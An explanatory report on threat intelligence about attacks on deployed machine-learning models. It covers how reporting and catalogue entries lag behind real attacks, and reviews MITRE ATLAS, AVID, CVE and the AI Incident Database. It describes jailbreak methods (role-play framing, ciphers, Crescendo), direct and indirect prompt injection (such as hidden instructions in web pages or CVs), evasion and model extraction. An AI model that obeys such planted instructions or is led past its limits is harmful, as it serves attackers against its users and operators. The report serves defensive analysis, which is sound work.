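# Threat intelligence on attacks against deployed machine learning models: its sources, its delays and their effect on defence

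## Attacks on models in use, threat intelligence, and how its delay is counted

Threat intelligence is information, collected and assessed, about who attacks, how they do it, and which signs defenders can recognise an attack by. Security teams have long gathered it about computer viruses, phishing and network break-ins. A newer branch covers attacks on deployed models, which are trained machine learning models that real users or other software can send inputs to, such as a spam filter, a bank's face check or a chatbot. The people who run these models have to learn of a new attack before they can update their defences against it. Many in the field say that this news reaches them late, and that published research in particular lags behind what attackers already do. Testing that claim requires a clear idea of the attacks, a few security terms, and a way of counting delay in days.

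### What the attacks do

An inference-time attack works through the inputs or queries a model receives in use and does not alter its training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by the attacker's aim. The attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, extract private information from it or, with generative models, get round the limits its owner has set.

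Evasion is the oldest kind of attack. A spammer replaces some letters in a product's name with look-alike symbols, the spam filter no longer recognises the name, and the message reaches the inbox. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can calculate which small change to an input will change its answer. An attacker without a copy can send variants and watch the results, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, work out the change on that, and use it against the real target. Actual attackers may use none of these three methods. Analysts of one commercial phishing-page detector found attackers cropping, masking and blurring images.

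A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to break its provider's rules. For example, when a chatbot refuses to explain how to open a certain lock, a user might ask for a scene in which a locksmith teaches an apprentice, and get the explanation as dialogue. This exploits a conflict between two things the provider trained the model to do, which are to follow the user's instructions and to refuse certain requests. Other jailbreaks exploit the fact that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than general training, so the model can understand a request in a cipher or an uncommon language without refusing it.

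In prompt injection, an attacker's text makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the application developer's. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer types something into a shop's support bot that makes it ignore the shop's instructions and print the shop's confidential price rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material the model reads, and the user can be the victim. For example, a hotel puts invisible text on its web page telling AI assistants to recommend it, and a traveller who asked for a fair comparison gets an advertisement. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to generative models taking in data and instructions through the same channel.

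*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) credits the term "prompt injection" to Simon Willison, who coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. People now use the term for attacks on language-model applications in general, including jailbreaks, so two sources' counts of prompt injections may cover different attacks.

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour through queries. For example, a firm might send 100,000 photographs to a rival's paid image-labelling service, keep the labels, and train its own model on them. According to work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, attackers cannot make an exact copy, and even a functionally equivalent one generally takes too much computation to be practical. But extraction is often a step towards something else, and a rough copy may be good enough for preparing an evasion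 attack where the defender cannot observe it.

Language models also memorise some of their training data. An attacker who types the opening of a letter from that data may get the rest back, including a real person's telephone number. Larger models are more prone to this, and extraction works better when the attacker already has more of the text.

Finally, attackers can deliberately overload a model to raise costs and cause delays. For example, they can use many accounts at once to send a support bot a short message requesting an endlessly repetitive task, which makes other customers wait. They can also plant such a request in a document, where it is triggered when someone asks the model for a summary.

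### Attacks on a model and attacks made with one

A fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot and then has it write phishing emails has carried out two attacks, the first on the model and the second, using the model, on the people who receive the emails. The defences against the second are mail filters and wary recipients. If the chatbot had written the emails without objection, the fraudster would not have attacked the model. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that get round a model's restrictions "misuse enablement". They classify the methods without regard to the misuse that follows, because much the same methods serve very different misuses.

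In indirect prompt injection, the attacker targets a model and then uses it as a tool, for example by planting an instruction that makes an email assistant forward its owner's mailbox. The attack still belongs among attacks on models because the defender's chance to stop it is at the model's input.

Published counts often mix attacks on models with the misuse of models. Anvilogic, a security vendor, describes a scheme by Thomas Roccia that groups manipulated prompts with the abuse of a model's normal functions, such as drafting persuasive messages or generating malicious code. This grouping is sensible for someone monitoring a log of prompts, where both appear, but a total over the whole scheme does not measure attacks on models. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) pools 93 threats, including both tampering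 at training time and attacks at inference time. Of these, 55 came from peer-reviewed papers and only 38 from two public collections of attacks and incidents. A large count of "attacks on AI" can therefore include relatively few actual attacks on models in use.

### Techniques, indicators and signatures

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes threat intelligence as a process of collecting, analysing and sharing information so that organisations can anticipate, detect and respond to attacks. Defenders share this information at different levels of generality. A technique is a way of attacking described generally enough to cover many single attacks, such as hiding instructions for the model in a web page. An indicator is a concrete trace that a defender can look up, such as a network address, a string of text or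 a file hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents and in practice unique to that file. A signature is a fixed rule that flags inputs matching a known pattern. A detector is the part of a system that flags or blocks hostile inputs or outputs. It may be made up of signatures, or it may be a trained classifier with no written rules.

Defenders have to discover an indicator of compromise, assess it, share it and load it into security products. They should eventually remove it, since a stale indicator mostly produces false alarms. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, describes this cycle and the "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. From bottom to top, the levels are hashes, network addresses, domain names, traces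 that an attack leaves on machines and networks, the attacker's tools, and the attacker's techniques. Indicators higher in the pyramid last longer, but they identify an attack less precisely and are much harder to find. In January 2023 the open intelligence community AlienVault held about 5.5 million file hashes of one common type and 631 entries for groups of attackers with their combinations of techniques.

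Simple indicators are useful against malware. Different criminals often use the same program, so one hash can block it whoever is using it. Paine and colleagues describe a set of indicators that helped organisations look for APT33, a state-sponsored group: nine hashes and email subject lines, five addresses and seven domain names. Many attackers defeat hashes by recompiling the program, but that takes some work, and moving to new servers takes more.

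### Why prompts slip past indicators

A hostile prompt works through its meaning, which can be expressed in many ways. If ten words in a request each have three acceptable wordings, counting the original, there are 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, versions, each with a different hash. Vassilev and colleagues list other ways to disguise a request, such as encodings, simple ciphers, symbols in place of letters, words split into pieces and translation into less common languages. They also mention a forbidden word drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters, which got past a chatbot that censored the word in plain English. Attackers can automate the rewriting by having one language model propose variants and another judge the answers until a variant works.

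A network address is not much more useful to a defender, because a jailbreak can arrive from an ordinary customer account over an ordinary connection, with no attacker's server to find and block. Sometimes no single message is hostile. In the Crescendo method, the user starts with harmless-looking questions and moves in small steps towards the forbidden answer, so the attack is visible only in the conversation as a whole.

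Indicators can still help here. Paine and colleagues point out that an attacker may not change even a fragile indicator, so a defender who fails to block a known one misses a chance to stop an attack. People who copy a jailbreak from a forum, for example, may well paste it unaltered. Indirect injection also leaves a more concrete indicator, the location of the planted text. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which passes on findings by the research team X-Labs, gives website domains as indicators for ten injections found on live sites.

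Roccia has proposed "indicators of prompt compromise", which are patterns in the text of a prompt that suggest an attack or misuse. They are broader than an exact string and narrower than a technique, and their wider reach makes them less precise. dogesec, a vendor that has adopted the idea, gives the example of a prompt that asks for stored customer records and might pass for a debugging request. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest searching by similarity as well as by exact match, using codes that are similar for similar items. Their worked indicators, though, are file hashes and network addresses tied to malicious model files, and their review includes prompts only as research datasets. Similarity also depends on what the measure compares. One based on letters will match a prompt with two words changed but miss its translation into Zulu.

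Lists of things to block spread between organisations faster than any other threat intelligence, but they are the least effective kind against reworded prompts. Defenders depend more on descriptions of techniques, which take longer to write and to turn into a working detector, so the delay is worth measuring.

### Six dates and the lags between them

The history of one attack technique has up to six dates. One of them, the date of the first paper, can be two dates, because researchers often post a manuscript (a preprint) well before a journal or conference publishes the reviewed version. The right-hand column below follows an invented case in which job applicants hide instructions in their CVs so that a screening model ranks them first.

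| Date | What sets it | Day in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| First use | An attacker first turns the technique on a model in real use | 0 |
| First observation | A defender first recognises the attack, whether or not anyone else hears of it | 40 |
| First public report | Someone describes the attack where other defenders can read about it | 61 |
| Detector update | A detector that flags the technique goes into service | 75 |
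| First paper: preprint | Researchers post a manuscript on the technique | 120 |
| Catalogue entry | A public catalogue adds the technique | 200 |
| First paper: reviewed version | A journal or conference publishes the paper | 330 |

A lag is the difference between two of these dates:

lag(A → B) = date of B − date of A

In the invented case, the lag from first use to first observation is 40 days, from observation to public report 21, and from report to detector update 14. For those 75 days, no defence built for the attack was in place. The lag from public report to first paper is 59 days if counted to the preprint and 269 if counted to the reviewed version. Both figures are correct for the dates they use, so people can support opposite claims about whether research is slow by choosing different ones.

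These events can occur in a different order. Researchers may describe a technique before any attacker uses it, which makes the lag from first use to first paper negative. A preprint may also be the first public report, so that the lag between report and paper is zero. The dates of observation and update depend on the defender. The firm in the example updated on day 75, but a firm that relies on the catalogue alone would not have heard of the attack until day 200.

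Measuring a delay from first use requires deciding what counts as a use and fixing the definition of the technique. A researcher's demonstration does not count: Vassilev and colleagues mention several evasions of commercial malware and email filters that researchers carried out and that led to no attacks in the wild. A broader definition of the technique makes first use earlier and lengthens every delay measured from it. Researchers had described evasion of spam filters by 2004, so a delay measured for "evasion" starts much earlier than one measured for "instructions hidden in a CV".

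### Two limits on every measured lag

The date of first use is usually unknown, because the attack may be older than the earliest surviving trace of it. Suppose the firm in the example keeps its logs for 30 days. On day 40 it recognises the attack, searches backwards, and finds the earliest hostile CV on day 10. It will report 30 days from first use to observation instead of the true 40, and 65 days from first use to update instead of 75. A lag counted from the earliest known use is therefore a lower bound. Paine and colleagues recommend searching old records for new indicators to uncover past attacks, but note that retention policies limit how far back the search can go. Such searches are even less effective for prompts, because older versions of the attack may have been worded differently.

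The same gap can reverse a conclusion about whether researchers or attackers came first. If a preprint appears 30 days before the earliest known attack, research seems to have led by a month. If an older log then revealed an attack 50 days before that one, the attackers would have been 20 days ahead. Lags between two public dates, such as those of a report and its catalogue entry, don't have this problem.

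The other limit is that attacks nobody reports never enter the sample. Krawczyk and colleagues say that many attacks on AI systems go unreported. If attackers first use ten techniques on the same day, and six are publicly reported within a year, after 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 120 days, the average lag for those six is 60 days. The four still unreported after a year each have a lag of at least 365 days. Including them raises the average to at least 182 days and the median (the middle value) from 50 days to 105. This correction requires knowing that there were ten techniques, and in practice nobody knows how many unreported ones to add.

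The bias also makes recent reporting look faster than it was, so delays could appear to shrink over the years even if nobody's behaviour had changed. In a study done at the end of 2026, techniques that attackers first used that year cannot show a reporting lag longer than twelve months, whereas techniques first used in 2023 can show lags of three years.

Data from reported attacks underestimate the lag from first use to public report, because the missing cases are the slow ones. They could underestimate or overestimate the lag from first use to a defender's own observation, because some unreported attacks went unnoticed for years, while others were spotted within the hour by a company that fixed the problem and never mentioned it.

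## Public catalogues of techniques, flaws and incidents

A defender who wants to know when an attack became public, or whether anyone has actually carried it out, will often look first in a public catalogue. Catalogues are free to read, and most give each entry a number and a date, but they record different things. In the invented case of the CVs, a catalogue of techniques would describe hiding instructions in a document that a model reads. A catalogue of flaws would name the screening product that followed those instructions, and an incident database would describe what happened at the firm and who was harmed. One attack may therefore appear in all of them or in only one, so adding their totals together makes no sense.

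### Techniques: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attack techniques called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a reference page for security analysts, ATLAS began in 2020 as a matrix of attacks that MITRE built with Microsoft and others. Its layout comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Techniques are grouped under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage of an attack, and some are divided into narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also lists mitigations, or defensive measures, and case studies, each of which matches the steps of one attack to techniques.

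Suppose an attacker wants to get pictures of counterfeit goods past a marketplace's image classifier. The attacker opens a seller's account to send inputs to the model (the tactic AI Model Access), uploads thousands of pictures, notes which ones the classifier rejects, and trains a copy on the results (the technique Create Proxy AI Model). The attacker uses the copy to work out how to alter the pictures (Craft Adversarial Data) and posts the altered ones (Evade AI Model).

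MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics in release 2026.07 of its data file, and 14 of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on a particular model). Many entries therefore describe actions such as stealing passwords, moving from one machine to another or tampering with training data, so the total number of techniques is a poor measure of how many inference-time attacks ATLAS covers.

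ATLAS has grown quickly, as the table shows. The 2021 figures come from MITRE's release notes (2021) and the 2025 figures from its *Updates* (2025). For 2026, AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of the May data file, lists 101 techniques, while the training company EC-Council counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The larger number presumably includes sub-techniques, which would number 69.

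| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 2026 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

ATLAS gained 18 case studies in the first four years of this period and 24 in roughly the next year. Attacks may have become more common, but MITRE also had more help. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with its member companies. The project contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. Of the 16 companies they thank, five are banks, and most of the rest are large technology, security or consulting firms. The catalogue probably covers attacks that concern such companies better than attacks on a small online shop.

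The attacks that contributors work on also affect which techniques are added. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, which were developed with the security company Zenity and all concern AI agents or the services around them. Only one is a form of prompt injection. Others include finding out how an agent is configured and collecting passwords from the documents it can search, which an attacker might do after a successful injection.

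### How entries get into ATLAS, and how long they wait

Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies to ATLAS, and Cunningham and Dotter say that new submission procedures have made this easier. Trend Micro, a security vendor, has described one case study that MITRE accepted, about tampering with a model's supply chain. The company wrote it in ATLAS's file format and matched each stage of the attack to an ATLAS technique. It boasted that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, but it does not say how many proposals MITRE turned down, so the number does not show how strict MITRE is.

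In 2026 MITRE moved to monthly releases. Between June 2021 and October 2025 it had published updates in 18 different months, on average one every three months, with a gap of seven months in 2024. An entry finished on a random day in that period would have waited about two months for the next update, and longer if some updates changed only the website. With monthly releases the average wait is about two weeks. This shortens only the last step, between finishing an entry and publishing it. If attackers use a technique for a year before anyone submits it, monthly releases cut the total delay from about 14 months to about 12 and a half. MITRE has also produced a first "Rapid Response Report", meant to get analysis of major incidents to defenders sooner, which could shorten the earlier steps too.

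Each technique in the data file has a creation date, which is one of the six dates needed to measure lags. However, the creation date can evidently be later than an entry's first appearance. The file gives January 2022 for the tactic Reconnaissance, yet the October 2021 release already contained 14 tactics imported from ATT&CK, which then had exactly 14, including Reconnaissance. Modification dates are even less helpful. The first several techniques in the file all have the modification date 27 May 2026, which suggests a bulk edit, and the July release as a whole still has that date too.

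### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

The September 2025 release also introduced a maturity field, which describes the evidence that a technique works or that attackers use it. MITRE defines three levels:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
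- *Realized*: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

Hiding instructions in a CV would count as "feasible" if researchers got a laboratory model to follow them, and as "demonstrated" if a company's own testers fooled a realistic copy of its screening system. It would count as "realized" once real applicants used it on a working system and someone documented the incident.

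This field helps show whether research or attackers came first, because it separates techniques known only from experiments from those seen in attacks. Users of the ATLAS website can now filter by it. But a count of realized techniques depends on how one treats sub-techniques. MITRE rates "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", which means collecting published models, data or software for use in an attack, as realized, but rates the sub-technique of collecting datasets as only demonstrated. Defenders therefore cannot assume that attackers have used every version of a broad technique rated "realized".

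The rating can also be too low, because a technique that attackers have used stays at "demonstrated" or "feasible" if no victim has reported it. MITRE rates searching published research for weaknesses in a type of model as "demonstrated", so it evidently has no documented incident in which a real attacker did this. That is only weak evidence that attackers ignore research, since a victim would rarely find out what the attacker had been reading.

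The maturity field is also hard to use for measuring lags because entries have no separate date for the rating. Finding out when a technique became "realized" requires comparing successive releases, which is possible only from September 2025 onwards. Even then, the comparison shows only when MITRE changed the rating, which may be long after the incident.

Some ATLAS case studies describe exercises, so the number of case studies is only an upper limit on the number of real incidents in the catalogue. MITRE says that ATLAS draws on observations of real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. EC-Council nevertheless calls all 57 case studies "real-world", and CyberDefenders says that they are real attacks on real systems. Trend Micro says in its announcement that its case study comes from a real-world data poisoning attack, but it names no victim and gives no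 date, and its figures are for exposed servers that an attacker *could* have used.

### Flaws: AVID and the CVE list

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which takes submissions from contributors. Each vulnerability in AVID can have several reports, which are concrete examples of it. When Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange reviewed the database in March 2026, they found 40 vulnerabilities on its website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and ten reports, only two of them more recent than 2023. A defender would learn little from it about the attacks of the past two years.

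AVID also covers more than attacks. Its classification has branches for ethics and performance as well as one for security, which includes adversarial examples and model theft. One of the 2025 reports involves no attack. It describes a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and whose output for a neutral sentence about where a film was shot changed with the name of the country. Someone had described the problem on Twitter on 19 March 2022, so it took at least two years and nine months to reach AVID.

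The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is the standard public register of software flaws. Each record has a number, so people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A companion naming scheme identifies the affected products and versions, which Foundjem and colleagues call essential for managing the risk. If version 4.2 of an image library crashes when it opens a malformed file, and version 4.3 fixes this, users can check their version and update it.

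Public catalogues of flaws suit the software around a model. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, examined 854 machine learning software projects and found that flaws were most prominent in the widely used tools TensorFlow, OpenCV and Notebook. The most frequent types were denial of service and buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Developers correct these ordinary programming errors by changing the code.

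A flaw in a model's behaviour is much harder to record in this way. Suppose a jailbreak works on a chatbot in three attempts out of ten. The provider retrains the model overnight without changing the product's name, and the same prompt now works once in ten attempts, while a reworded version works four times. It is unclear which version of the model was affected and whether the provider has fixed the flaw. The original prompt may also work on two competitors' models, so there is no single product to name. Customers who find the record can't install an update, because the model runs on the provider's computers. People may also disagree about whether the answer was a failure, for example if a novelist asked about poisons.

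Some attacks through a model's inputs fit a CVE record much better. If a hidden instruction can make an email assistant forward the whole mailbox, the product is easy to name, and the vendor can require the user's approval before the assistant forwards anything. The CVE record would describe what the application allows. The model would still tend to follow planted instructions, and other applications built on it could have the same problem without a record of their own.

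Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that AI has no widely accepted standard for classifying weaknesses comparable to CVE. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, lists common types of attack on AI, but its guide is not a database of flaws. Krawczyk and colleagues also describe a proposal by Pispa and Halunen to classify each flaw by the phase of the model's life in which it occurs, the qualities it affects, such as accuracy or privacy, and its impact, rated on a seven-level scale. If an altered traffic sign misled a car's classifier, for example, the flaw would be classified as a deployment-phase flaw that affects accuracy and safety. The scheme doesn't need a version number, but someone who runs a model still couldn't look up whether it has the flaw.

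### Incidents: the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm and near-harm involving AI systems. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports. Several people or newspapers may describe the same event, so the number of reports about an incident mostly reflects how much attention it got. Many incidents involved no attacker, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a mistaken face match that contributed to a wrongful arrest.

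Finding the attacks among these incidents is laborious because there is no standard field for the method of attack. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, nearly every record has a title, a description, an approximate date, the organisation alleged to have used the system, the system itself and the people harmed. Volunteers can add detail through optional classification schemes. One of these, Goals, Methods and Failures, has fields for the system's purpose, its technology and the cause of its failure, and annotators can state their confidence and quote supporting passages. But annotators fill in the optional fields inconsistently, so most reports have only the standard ones. Someone looking for evasion or prompt injection has to read the descriptions, which may not explain the technique.

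The focus on harm also leaves out many attacks. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, another of the optional schemes, requires someone who experienced harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. A jailbreak posted on a forum may have no identifiable victim. In the CV case, the victims are honest applicants who lost their places on the shortlist and would have no way of knowing it. The database accepts near-harms and has a separate category for potential harms, but somebody still has to notice the attack and make it public.

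Because the incident dates are approximate, they are useful only for measuring long delays. A date that is uncertain by two weeks can show that a catalogue was a year behind, but not whether a preprint appeared ten days before or after the attack.

### Comparing the catalogues with published research

Two studies from Polytechnique Montréal looked for threats missing from ATLAS. In the first, Tidjon and Khomh collected what they describe as 89 real attack scenarios, though their counts by source add up to 88: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the literature. The October 2021 release of ATLAS also had 15 case studies in total. In the second, from December 2025, Foundjem and colleagues took 26 of their 93 threats from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and the rest from papers.

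The incident database thus supplied about 68% of the first collection and 13% of the second. One study counted scenarios and the other counted distinct threats, so the lower share does not show that the database had become less useful. The second collection lacked some of the 33 case studies that ATLAS had by September 2025, so Foundjem and colleagues either used an older release or left some out. They also used a system based on a language model to extract techniques from more than 300 articles. Their paper wrongly gives GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images. This error is a reason to check the paper's classifications before relying on them.

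Foundjem and colleagues say that they found several threats beyond ATLAS's coverage at the time. The examples in their summary can be compared with ATLAS itself:

| Threat described as missing | Related entry in ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Stealing commercial language models by querying them | Create Proxy AI Model covers copying a private model through repeated queries |
| Leaks of training data that a model has memorised | Exfiltration via AI Inference API is a possible match |
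| Jailbreaks and altered images found by using the model's own preferences between two inputs | Entries exist for jailbreaks and for evasion, but these are broader |

The claim about model stealing is the easiest to test. A copy of ATLAS kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat intelligence, describes model extraction through repeated queries. The copy is undated but probably older, because it uses "ML" in names where ATLAS now uses "AI". ATLAS therefore probably had this technique before the second Montréal study came out, though not necessarily an example involving a commercial language model. The threat in the last row is a particular way of searching for inputs that work. An overview of attacks could reasonably list it under jailbreaks or evasion, but someone building a detector might want a separate entry, because a long series of comparison questions could be a useful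 warning sign. The study is better evidence that ATLAS lacks detail than that it omits whole types of attack.

Krawczyk and colleagues rate ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature and reliable of the sources they reviewed. They call AVID promising but short of contributors, find the public datasets of attack prompts uneven in quality, and consider the available sources incomplete overall. They based these judgements on reading the sources and the literature on them, and do not report checking a sample of entries against the original events. A high rating therefore means that a catalogue is well organised and in active use, but its individual entries may still be wrong.

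### Tracing a count of 500 attacks

The review by Krawczyk and colleagues also shows how a catalogue's name can make a figure seem more credible. As evidence of the scale of attacks on AI, the review cites an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks recorded in the "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset". Of these, 53.6% (268) targeted the model, 35.2% (176) the data and 11.2% (56) the deployment.

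The 500 records cannot be ATLAS case studies, because there were only 33 of those in September 2025 and 57 in 2026. The full data file that MITRE distributes had only 278 entries in 2026, counting tactics, techniques, sub-techniques, mitigations and case studies, so 500 separate records could not have been selected from it. Someone could have produced them by splitting case studies into steps, adding attacks from elsewhere or generating artificial examples, and the percentages would mean something different in each case.

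Krawczyk and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Olutimehin and colleagues, *Adversarial threats to AI-driven systems*, as their source. They do not say who compiled the dataset or how, and its origin has not been established. The dataset's name alone is not good evidence that MITRE produced it.

In the same paragraph of their review, Krawczyk and colleagues say the 89 scenarios in the first Montréal study came from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, but 13 of them came from the literature. This small slip counts some published research as catalogue records. The figure of 500 matters more, because a reader who trusted it would think there were about nine times as many recorded attacks as ATLAS has case studies, and might also conclude that only one attack in nine was aimed at a model's deployment.

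## Academic papers and why they often come after real attacks

Academic papers describe attacks in far more detail than a catalogue entry can. A typical paper names the model, states what the attacker knows and gives a success rate. Whether a paper comes out before or after real attacks depends largely on how its authors learned of the attack.

### How researchers learn of attacks

Mostly, they invent them. A researcher takes a model, decides what the attacker may know, and searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. If the attacker has a full copy of the model, the usual tool is the gradient, which gives, for each part of the input, how much a small change there would raise the model's error. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeats this step:

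next input = clip(current input + step size × sign of the gradient)

For a picture, each step makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the error. Clipping keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of the original so that people don't notice the change. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, ran this method 100 times against a small image classifier. It worked every time and needed about seven queries on average, compared with about 63 for a method that uses only the model's answers.

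Researchers also collect attacks from public sources, such as forums and PhishTank, a list of phishing pages, but these collections become outdated. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used 15,000 ordinary phishing pages that other researchers had taken from PhishTank and released in 2018. They checked that the pages still looked like the brands' current websites, but the collection can't contain any trick that phishers adopted after its release.

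Companies rarely let researchers see the attacks they receive. One exception is *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025), which studied ten months of phishing messages that staff at five companies had reported. All of these messages had got past every filter in place, so the study covered attacks that had worked.

### "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"

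*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the main statement of the gap between research and practice. Its six authors worked at two universities and at Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence. Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) recalled in their conference talk that the idea for the paper followed a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

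By the paper's count, 88 of the 1,549 papers at the four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Focuses on attacks rather than defences | 72% |
| Considers only deep learning (neural networks) | 89% |
| Tests on image data | 63% |
| Considers malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
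| Experiments on a real machine learning system | 20% |
| Never mentions economics | 27% |

The count excludes machine learning conferences and ends before chatbots came into wide use, so it is weak evidence about research on jailbreaks or prompt injection.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for real attacks. In August 2022, they searched the AI Incident Database for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" and got two and six results, respectively. This is weak evidence, because the database has no standard field for the method of attack. They therefore asked a security company for data from its commercial phishing detector, which compares screenshots of web pages with the look of known brands.

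In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 of them as uncertain, which sent them to human analysts. Two of the authors searched these pages for possible deliberate attempts at evasion and stopped when they had found 100, after examining 4,600 pages (about 2%). The other pages they examined were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

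The 100 evasive pages used simple tricks. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Many pages combined several tricks. Blurring, cropping and stretching stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by cost. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. Researchers usually count queries instead, and only three of the 88 papers gave a cost in money. A 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors showed how misleading query counts can be. The winners, a team of two, needed only 320 queries but submitted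 their last solution on day 42. One person working alone came third with 608 queries and had finished by day 12. The winners spent some of their time waiting deliberately, but a phisher would probably prefer the faster method.

In the phishing study, analysts saw only the pages that the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any page that fooled it completely. Such a page would have received a confident score, which is the result an attacker using gradients would be trying for. Analysts also can't tell from a blurred logo how the phisher chose the blur. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain that no gradients were involved, and they ended their talk with the same question and the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the slide. They say the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker.

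### What later work adds

Some later papers state the finding more firmly than the original paper. Eykholt and colleagues report that none of the evasive pages used any existing adversarial attack. Yuan and colleagues describe the 9,000 uncertain pages as phishing pages that the detector missed, although an uncertain score is not the same as a miss.

Other papers extend the argument to network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), an outsider has neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it. The measurements the detector uses also depend on each other, so an attacker can't change one freely. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. Both papers support the reasoning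 but add no new observations of attackers, and they cite work by Apruzzese and his co-authors on what real attackers do.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues used a survey of 271 practitioners to compare the six most studied attacks with the way people use AI at work. They too found a gap between the two.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes up the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, which may matter less than it seems to. An attacker could instead try random changes, keep the best one and repeat, which is much the same search with a less efficient way of choosing the next step. If so, a gradient attack that works in the laboratory still reveals a weakness that an attacker might find by guessing. The number of guesses needed depends on the system, and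 someone may notice the attempts before the attacker succeeds.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether evasive pages still fool people, a question most papers on phishing detectors leave out. They showed pages to 470 participants, half of whom saw ordinary phishing and half of whom saw evasive pages, mixed in both cases with genuine ones. Three of the four laboratory alterations fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did, but people spotted pages with added typing errors more often. The evasive pages from July 2022 were also easier to spot than ordinary phishing. Crude tricks therefore make pages less convincing, though phishers evidently still find them worth using. Participants knew that the study was about phishing, so people going about their business would probably have caught fewer phishing pages of every kind.

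### Lack of access to production logs

The most obvious reason researchers are late is that they can't see the attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues list the obstacles on their conference poster: real systems are closed to research, outsiders who test one can't see inside it, and reaching the people who run it is daunting.

Facebook's spam defences illustrate the second obstacle. A post has to pass checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a classifier evaluates its content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check blocked the post, and identical posts may get different responses. An outside researcher would see no more than the spammer does. A laboratory copy of the content classifier omits the earlier checks, which stop most attacks.

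The phishing study would not have been possible without the company's help. The company shared pages from July 2022, and the preprint is dated 29 December, about five months after the last of those attacks. The tricks were decades old, so the logs revealed no new technique, but they let researchers show that old methods still worked against a modern detector and measure how common each one was. Lack of access therefore seems a better explanation for why evidence of a technique's use is missing than for why techniques are discovered late.

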